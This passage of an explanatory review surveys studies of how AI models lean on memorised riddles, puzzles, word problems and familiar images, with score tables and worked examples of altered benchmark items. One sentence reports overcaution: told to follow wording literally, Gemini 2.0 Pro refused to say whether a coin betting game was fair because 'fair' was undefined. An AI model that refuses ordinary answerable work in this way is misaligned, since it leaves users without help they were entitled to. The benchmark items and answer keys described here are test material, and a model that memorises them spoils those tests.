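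Some pairs are poor tests of whether a model can switch between the two kinds of reasoning. By the researchers' answer key, five of the 30 originals have a literal answer. One is about something that looks and behaves like a cat but isn't one, and the answer is a kitten. Some altered riddles still have a clever solution. In one original, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and he saves himself by saying that he will be hanged. In the altered version, he goes free if he tells the truth, so any true statement saves him, but saying that he will be hanged still works too. The researchers accepted both answers, so such riddles do not explain the models' low scores.

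Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than people on the altered riddles and treated only about 3% of them as if they contained a trick. It may have used extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model did, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5, and users could not switch it off in the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Extended reasoning would not fully explain the result, however, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also normally uses it, scored only 47.0%.

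### Riddles the models could recite

Scores might have dropped for reasons other than the models' memory of the originals, such as more awkward wording in the altered riddles or stricter grading of them. Fascendini and colleagues therefore measured how well each model knew each original by giving it the first 40% of the riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often did not identify the riddle, and a longer one left little to recite except stock phrases such as "How is that possible?"

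They then compared recitation with accuracy, using odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) of improvement in recitation, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. At the models' average scores, accuracy would rise from about 85% to 89% on an original and fall from about 51% to 44% on its altered version.

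The researchers found that knowing a riddle's original answer helped models with the original version and hurt them with the altered one. This is stronger evidence than the gap in scores because most other explanations predict a different result. A more capable model, or a more clearly written riddle, should produce better results on both versions. Awkward wording in the altered riddles should lower scores whether or not a model can recite the original.

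The result is a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. The effect on altered riddles is modest compared with the overall gap of 34 points. Llama 3.3 70B could recite only 10% of the originals but still scored 23 points lower on the altered versions. It may have learned some answers without memorizing the exact words, or learned more generally that questions phrased like riddles have tricks.

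A model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43% of the original riddles, but on the altered versions Claude scored 34.6% and Gemini scored 86.0%. They differed in whether they checked the remembered answer against the question.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found a related sign that models use outside knowledge, this time on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. After the researchers altered the examples in a puzzle, models sometimes gave answers that they could not have worked out from what remained. The models may have remembered the published solution or used general knowledge of a well-documented language, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

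### Classic puzzles made trivial

The same problem occurs with puzzles that normally require mathematics. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one to make the answer obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles".

In the original version of one riddle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on. After all 100 people have passed, 10 lockers are open. The edited version stops after the second person, so 50 lockers are open. A Gemini model still answered 10.

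Another puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. Can they all become the same colour? Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two must reach zero, so their numbers must differ by a multiple of three at the start. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is now yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which leaves them all maroon.

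OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the edited version, but it used the argument about multiples of three. That argument doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become one colour, only that nothing rules it out. Scoring only the final answer misses this kind of mistake.

Four people graded the answers of ten models. All ten did worse on the easy versions, by between 13 and 62 percentage points. The table shows five of the models. The last column shows how many of the 97 edited puzzles each model got wrong by giving almost exactly the old solution. Malek and colleagues call this "delirium" and did not count it for o3 or DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

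| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Edited puzzles (%) | Old solution repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 31 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 86.7 | 59.8 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 87.6 | 59.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 93.8 | 62.9 | 20 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 87.6 | 74.2 | – |

The graders also recorded "context corruption", meaning any assumption or step wrongly carried over from the original. They found it in 38 of o1's solutions, six of which had the right final answer, and in 80 solutions by the older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

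To check whether the models could solve such easy problems, the researchers reworded 64 of the edited puzzles without changing the logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this comparison did better on the reworded versions than on the edited ones, by 5 to 19 points. On these 64 puzzles, o3's gap between the originals and the edited versions disappeared. It scored 73% on the originals, 75% on the edited versions and 80% on the reworded ones.

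The researchers' choice of items exaggerates these differences. They told the people editing the puzzles to keep trying until large models gave wrong answers, so the scores do not show how often a typical edit causes a wrong answer. A model wrote each reworded version, and the researchers kept it only if that model could also solve it, so some of the gain from rewording may come from this selection. The repeated solutions are better evidence of memorisation, because the difficulty of an edited puzzle would not explain why a model repeats the old answer step by step.

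### Altered puzzles with a different answer

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by changing conditions, numbers or other details so that the answer changed. In one, a man needs exactly four litres of water to escape, and one of his jugs already contains four litres. He needs no pours, but a model answered that he needs one. Other variants replace the old trick with a new one. In one of these, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. In the familiar version the river is frozen, but here the day is hot and rainy, so the expected answer is that the dog is bald.

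Of the 11 models tested, o3 did best on the variants, with 59.7% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The researchers report that the best models were nearly perfect on the unchanged puzzles.

They compared reasoning with non-reasoning models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o did not, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not, and the older model solved 25 that Sonnet 4 did not. Each pair consists of two different models, so reasoning is not the only possible cause of the differences.

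The researchers split 50 worked solutions from the small open models into steps and checked each step's starting point and conclusion. About half of the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third reached a wrong conclusion. The most common fault in a starting point was too little evidence, followed by an assumption the puzzle did not support. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say recalled solutions and needless elaboration dominate the errors, but their categories include neither, so these counts cannot confirm that claim.

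### Reasoning helps less in RoR-Bench

The gains from reasoning in the two tests above were mostly measured by comparing different models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called RoR-Bench and includes two models tested both with and without extended reasoning. The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of picture problems, all in Chinese and mostly at primary school level. Seventeen people collected the original problems and changed a condition in each so that it needed a different kind of solution. They were not allowed to change only the numbers.

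One original problem asks how long a boat takes to return upstream after sailing downstream for eight hours. The boat's speed in still water is 15 km/h and the current flows at 3 km/h, so it travels 18 × 8 = 144 km downstream and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream instead of sailing. It covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km, so the return takes two hours. OpenAI's o1 again answered 12 hours.

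Each model tried every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives average scores for the text problems. The last column gives the scores when the prompt also included a guarantee that the question was correct and an instruction to follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
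| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 81.9 | 23.8 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, without | 73.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |

Reasoning improved both models' scores on the originals but made little difference on the altered problems. Apparently, a model that starts with the familiar method can use its extra reasoning to carry out that method. Repeated tries did not help much either. Given five tries at each altered problem, o1 solved only 43% of them at least once, so most of its failures were on problems it got wrong every time.

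Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. One example is finding the ball of different weight with an inaccurate balance. Models usually produced a solution anyway, and o1 scored 13.8% on these problems and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. Leaving them out would raise o1's score on the altered set only to about 34%, so they are not the main reason for its low score.

The average drop was smaller for picture problems (35 points) than for text problems (52 points). Many of the picture problems use images that resemble well-known visual illusions.

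RoR-Bench may underestimate the models because some of its answers are debatable. In one original problem, a police officer running at 5 m/s chases a thief who is 100 metres ahead and running at 3 m/s, so the officer catches him after 50 seconds. The altered version adds that the thief has not noticed the officer. The answer key gives 20 seconds, which is correct only if the thief is standing still, but the problem still states his running speed, and he could be running for another reason. Yan and colleagues checked o1's graded answers by hand and found 20 debatable cases among roughly 314, too few to account for the gap.

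### Whether the models assumed a misprint

A person who sees a famous riddle with one word changed may suspect a typo and answer the usual version. Models could be doing the same, which would often be helpful because people do misremember riddles. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the solver must find the probability that two of them collide. The expected answer is zero because they all go the same way. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which gives the familiar answer of three quarters. This was a sensible guess, since the variant's wording is odd.

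Open corrections of this kind seem to be a minority. Yan and colleagues checked o1's answers and found 12 cases in which it partly noticed the change but assumed something else. That is roughly a tenth of the about 110 failures its score implies on the altered text problems. The true share may be higher, because a model could also correct a supposed misprint without mentioning it. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 more often noted what a problem seemed to say and then returned to the usual reading.

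Another form of the objection is that nearly all questions that look like riddles do have a trick, so a model might reasonably expect one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if this counts as rational inference, the model still hasn't checked whether the question needs a trick. They are right about the process, but their reply doesn't settle whether the expectation is reasonable, which depends on how clear the question is. One altered riddle asks which of three doors is safest when the first leads to a room of nothing, the second to an assassin and the third to a lion that has not eaten for three days. The first door is plainly the safest, even if most other riddles have tricks.

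The human results also count against the objection, because people who read the same words usually took them literally. But these people knew they were in a study, in a quiet room at a university, so they had less reason than a chat assistant to suspect a typing error. The models also had to give one definitive answer and a single sentence of explanation, which left little room to point out a possible mistake. In ordinary use, the best response might be to answer the question as written and mention the familiar version.

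### What warnings and examples change

In RoR-Bench, telling models that the question contained no misprints raised the average score on altered text problems by only about five points. The score rose 11 points for o1 and fell two for Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S. Models' attempts to correct supposed misprints therefore probably explain some of the errors but not most of them, unless the models ignored the instruction.

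The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unchanged problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, because the model became too strict about wording. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a problem describes a betting game with coins and asks whether it is fair. Gemini refused to answer because the problem did not define "fair".

A model that sees the original problem and its solution before the altered one has even less reason to suspect a misprint, because whoever wrote the prompt evidently knows both versions. Adding the original and its solution raised nine leading models' scores on altered problems by an average of 5.2 points, or 12.5 points when combined with the instruction. Even then, o1 scored only 49.4%. Providing five other altered problems with their solutions raised scores by an average of 10.3 points.

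This approach helped more on unsolvable problems, but only for some models. With the instruction and one example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, avoid remembered solutions and unstated assumptions, and check the answer against the question. Accuracy on the variants rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points in the five open models. The most accurate, Qwen 2.5 7B, went from 49.7% to 56.4%.

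Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models pay too little attention to the changed words. They placed an unrelated classical Chinese poem before each problem, which should make such a weakness worse, but scores did not change consistently. They conclude that the models fail mainly because they have learned solutions too closely tied to familiar problems, and secondarily because they tend to assume the usual intention behind a question. The poem test is only indirect evidence, because a model may ignore an unrelated text and still overlook one changed word. In an informal trial in English, o1 answered the boat problem incorrectly when the boat was "drifting" or "floating", but noticed the difference when the question used both words. English speakers told the researchers that either word alone leaves it unclear whether the engine is running, so the second word may have removed an ambiguity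 as well as drawing attention to the change.

Most of these percentages are for models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in the riddle test, such as GPT-5.4, already have successors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 86.0% shows that a model can learn the original riddles well and still answer most altered versions correctly. Later models may do better, but the altered riddles are now public too. A model trained on them could answer correctly from memory, so a fair test of new models needs newly altered riddles.

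## Simple word problems with changed details

In the altered riddles, an edit makes the familiar answer or method wrong. Milder changes, such as new names, new numbers or an added irrelevant sentence, leave the method the same. A solver who knows the method should do equally well on every version, apart from slips in arithmetic. If a model's scores vary widely between versions, its success must depend on details that shouldn't matter.

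### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) presents four versions of a problem that a child could solve. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because he has Alice's M sisters and Alice herself.

| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order mentioned | Correct answer |
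|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

In 60 tries at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3, even when the prompt told it to think carefully and check its work. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 58.9% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and some never solved any version. On the versions a model did badly on, its most common answer was wrong, so taking that answer over many tries would not have helped.

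Chance cannot explain such swings. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of success on every version, its score over 60 tries would usually fall between 37% and 63%. But the researchers used a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next token more often. At their setting of 0.1, a model that would otherwise pick one of two tokens 60% of the time picks it 98% of the time. A small difference in probability can therefore look like complete success or failure. The researchers report the same main pattern at other settings.

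It is also unclear which detail caused the swing in GPT-4's results, because versions 3 and 4 differ both in their numbers and in whether sisters or brothers come first. The researchers acknowledge that their versions are not diverse enough.

They used three control questions about the same family to find out which step failed:

- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
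- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that failed the original problem did well on all three, and most of the swings disappeared. The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original. The models could evidently count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters, but they often failed to do so when the question was about her brother. As with two-hop questions, they could do each part but did not always combine them. However, the control is also easier, because asking for all the girls strongly hints that Alice should be included.

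The researchers also wrote a problem about male and female friends to see whether similar problems caused the same swings in scores. They specified that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends, which rules out complications such as half-sisters. Scores still varied widely between versions.

### Leaked questions and reasoning models

The paper's original title described the results as a "complete reasoning breakdown" in leading models. The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), makes the milder claim that most leading models generalise poorly. It also includes models trained to reason at length.

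Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved the original problem almost every time. It did much worse on a similar problem in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The original had been public since May, but the similar problem was still unpublished. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into Claude's training data. To show that a leak could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the problem about Alice and Bob. This makes a leak plausible, but the original was published only about a month before Claude's release, which left little time for it to enter the training data.

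To reduce this risk, the researchers tested reasoning models on the friends problem and two harder ones, about cousins and colleagues. Conventional models such as DeepSeek-V3 averaged below 20% on the three problems. Most of the larger open reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and their scores varied little. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, did much better than V3. The prompt told both models to think step by step, so the improvement probably came from training in extended reasoning and not just from writing out steps.

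Models that did well on advanced mathematics could still fail the friends problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only 58.8% on the friends problem. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem, which suggests that it made the same mistake nearly every time. Another 32-billion-parameter model, s1.1, scored 69.8% on the friends problem after training on only about 1,000 worked examples unrelated to that problem.

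According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the best conventional models of 2024 failed the cousins problem almost completely, but o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model, solved nearly every version. On the colleagues problem, o1-preview scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another, although only one number had changed. If the model had only 30 tries at each version, the study's minimum, a gap of just over 20 points could still be due to chance.

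### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

A larger test used GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,000 school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which first saw eight worked examples and then wrote out their reasoning. Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more.

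They also made versions with extra clauses, some of which affect the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. Two added clauses lower the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and give a 25% discount on bills over $10. A 60-minute call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

Other clauses were meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

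The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses that matter | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
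| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem had almost no effect on GPT-4o's score. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score, and it lowered o1-preview's far more than adding two clauses that required extra calculation. The difficulty for o1-preview was therefore deciding what to do with the irrelevant clause, not handling a longer problem. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause did not generally help.

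Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. In that data, a remark that a few items were different may often have been a cue to subtract them.

### How much variation chance predicts

Scores on the 50 sets of new questions varied by several points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues treated as a sign of fragile reasoning. But some variation is inevitable when a model sometimes makes mistakes. If it has probability p of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the answers are independent, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of

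√(100 × p × (1 − p))

For GPT-4o, with p = 0.95, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so 95% of sets should score between roughly 91 and 99. Its actual scores ranged from about 91 to 98. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, with p = 0.74, the expected range is about 65 to 83, and the actual range was about 69 to 81.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) use this kind of calculation in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* to argue that the variation is unsurprising. They also compared each model's score on the original questions with its average on the new ones. Only four of the 25 models showed a statistically significant difference, and one of those did better on the new questions. Across all the models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

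Larger numbers may explain part of that decline. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of this problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's larger ones. This 4.5-point difference is similar to the model's overall 5.9-point decline, though the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates.

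Arithmetic errors probably explain less of Gemma 2 9B's decline from 87% to 79.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. For a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right by only about two percentage points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that independent chances are the wrong standard. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve every version that changes only the names, so there should be almost no variation. They accept that the decline is not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard is reasonable for judging reliability, but a model that falls short of it may still know the method and apply it imperfectly.

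In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested 20 of the open models again, using a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change, but for four of them it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the larger numbers in the new questions.

They then tried other prompt formats on the eight models and found likely causes that differed between models. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new questions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. The small Gemma 2B recovered when the worked examples listed the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. They did not test any model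 with more than 30 billion parameters, and they did not use the questions with irrelevant clauses.

### Whether the irrelevant clauses were irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that adding irrelevant clauses significantly lowered performance in all 25 models, so chance does not explain the effect. A more serious objection is that some of the clauses could reasonably change the answer.

In one of the original examples, a café sells loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $90 − $30 = $60, since donating food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong if the question is about the purchase, but the word "if" makes the donation seem relevant.

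In a clearer example, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question asks how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the testers had Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. Of these, 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

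The testers kept only 117 clauses (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. They excluded the rest because a reasonable solver might use them in the calculation and reach a sensible answer that didn't match the answer key. In one rejected clause, officials reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. This should lower the player's total by three points, so an answer key with the original total would be wrong.

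The testers saw almost the same drop in accuracy as the original study when they included all the clauses. Accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points when they used only the 117 approved clauses, and none of these drops was statistically significant. They conclude that the models had mostly guessed, reasonably, that the extra information was there for a purpose.

The filter may have been too strict. It rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" but accepted "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off" in a question about a later period. Both describe the past and seem equally irrelevant. The rejected clause also resembles the one about last year's prices that misled o1-preview, so the filter may have removed some fair questions that models get wrong. A language model did the filtering, and it may misjudge the same clauses that mislead the models being tested. When Opus 4.6 judged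 the clauses instead, it accepted 36%, and its agreement with GPT-5.5 was fairly low. Scores still did not drop significantly on the clauses it accepted.

The sample of 117 questions is also small. At about 95% accuracy, the margin of error is roughly four points, so the test could miss a small drop but not one of 30 points. People's answers to these questions would be the best way to decide whether a clause is ambiguous, but neither team reports them.

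### What has improved

GPT-4o's results help show whether accuracy fell less in the 2026 test because of better models or better questions, since that test used the model's August 2024 version. In the original study, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when a question included an irrelevant clause. In the 2026 test, it fell by no more than about two points with the approved clauses. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning both times, so neither a newer model nor written reasoning can explain the difference. The choice of clauses must account for most of the difference, because the approved ones were either clearer or easier to ignore.

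Extended reasoning may still help models handle irrelevant clauses. In the original study, adding one lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 32, but these are different models, so the gap may have another cause. In the Alice study, extended reasoning more likely caused the improvement, because DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the same questions than the model it was built from.

The strongest models of 2024 were already only slightly sensitive to new names and numbers. Results on the Alice problem did swing widely, but the two best reasoning models in that study, o1-preview and o3-mini, date from September 2024 and January 2025. Kelly and colleagues tested families of easy questions and found that the strongest models of late 2026 are still somewhat inconsistent across similar questions.

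Models also still tend to use extra information when its purpose is unclear. In ordinary use, a model could answer that Oliver has 190 kiwis, or 185 without the small ones. Both GSM-Symbolic and the 2026 test score only a final number. The 2026 test takes the last number in the reply, here 185, so it would mark that answer wrong.

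## Pictures of familiar things with one detail changed

Researchers can change one detail in a picture of something familiar, as they can in a well-known riddle, so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A VLM asked how many stripes are on an Adidas shoe can count them, or recognise the brand and answer from memory. Both methods give three for an ordinary shoe, but only counting gives the right answer when a fourth stripe has been added.

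### Extra legs and extra stripes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 464 pictures in seven groups, each shown at three sizes. For the animals, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated realistic side views and then added one leg to each. The researchers kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. They also used image generators to alter the logos on shoes and cars.

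They drew the other pictures with code. These include flags with a star or stripe added or removed, chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) positions with one piece missing or replaced, and game boards with one row or column too many or too few. The rest are optical illusions, half of them altered, and newly invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours.

To check that the models knew the normal versions, Vo and colleagues showed them 66 unaltered pictures. They asked the models to identify what each picture showed and count the relevant parts, or, for an illusion, to name it and give the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in 2025, answered every question correctly. The check did not cover the invented grids because they had no familiar version.

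For each altered picture, the researchers had recorded the answer that would be right for the normal version, such as three stripes for the four-striped logo. They classed a wrong answer as biased if it matched this usual answer. In the grids, the usual answer was the one that fitted the surrounding pattern. The table shows averages for the five models.

| Pictures | Correct (%) | Usual answer (%) |
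|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Invented grids | 22.4 | 43.5 |

Across the seven groups, the models averaged 17.05% correct and gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. The illusions inflate the accuracy, because half of those pictures were unaltered and guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 50%. Without the illusions, the models averaged 11.4% correct and gave the usual answer 80.1% of the time.

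Random miscounting doesn't seem to explain the errors, even though most alterations changed a number by only one and a miscount could therefore produce the usual answer. A model that miscounted five legs at random should answer six about as often as four, but the models nearly always gave the usual number. They also repeated their mistakes. When o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had five tries at each question, they answered correctly at least once on only 26.6% of the questions.

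Showing the normal animal next to the altered one did not help. When asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered no in 11.8% of cases, far less often than random guessing would produce.

### What the surroundings contribute

Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Removing the background raised it by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. For animals, Vo and colleagues cut out the subject and cropped the picture. They redrew the flags and boards, which sometimes looked quite different from the originals. These edits therefore removed much of what made the subject recognisable, as well as the background.

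This suggests that recognising the subject leads a model to give the usual answer. Cropping also enlarges the remaining details, but this is probably not the main reason for the gain, since tripling the width of the pictures raised accuracy by less than three points. The invented grids show that surroundings can mislead a model even when it has no stored fact about the subject.

However, even without the context, the models often could not count the parts. Usual answers fell by 40.58 points, but only about half of these became correct answers. The rest became other wrong answers, which rose from 7.25% to 26.74%. For o4-mini, usual answers fell by 45 points and accuracy rose by only 12.

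### Smaller counts and larger changes

Some of these pictures require counting to 31 or more, which makes it hard to tell reliance on memory from poor counting. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small numbers in its 554 pairs of pictures, which cover 379 subjects. For each pair, Google's Nano Banana image generator made an ordinary picture and then edited it to change the number of one part, producing, for example, a car with six wheels or a cottage with three chimneys. The researchers checked every pair by hand.

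Sixteen VLMs answered questions about the pictures with reasoning switched off. Each question had four options, which always included the true number and the usual one. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. They chose the usual number for 39.1% of edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up more than three quarters of their errors on edited pictures, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options.

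Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on edited ones. Gemma 4 31B scored highest on the edited pictures, at 64.6%. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting.

The average of 49.5% is much higher than the 17.05% in the earlier test, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because many of the edits are larger and the questions are multiple-choice. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

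Models also gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of cases) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%). Accuracy ranged from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for houses. Expectations may be weaker for houses, since a cottage with three chimneys is unusual but not strange.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The picture alone was apparently enough to bring the usual number to mind, so to speak, without any help from the question. Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways of reducing the errors:

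| Change | Models | Average gain on edited pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 |
| Extended reasoning | 4 | 3.8 |
| Strengthening the network's use of the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 |

Blurring helped much less than removing backgrounds did in the earlier test. The parts left sharp may still have shown what the subject was, as a bird's leg does.

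### Pictures that only look like illusions

The well-known answer to a classic illusion is that things are not as they look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, made look-alikes of ten such pictures with the trick removed. In his versions, one Müller-Lyer line really is much longer than the other, and the duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck.

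GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. They also treated some of the plain control pictures, which Ullman had not designed to resemble illusions, as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the look-alikes as illusions. That result is weaker evidence about vision, because the models may have relied on the question's false description. The test was also small, with one look-alike for each illusion.

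Vo and colleagues found the same error in most of the 2025 models they tested. On six illusions, the five models averaged 78.0% accuracy on the originals and 23.7% on versions altered to reverse the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, did better on the altered versions.

Newer models make fewer errors when the question is clear. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked for the physical facts, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without.

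When asked how the figures looked, both models still made the kind of error Ullman described on four of them. In the Kanizsa triangle, notches in separate discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle in at least 90% of tries. In a preliminary check, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' reasoning before they replied.

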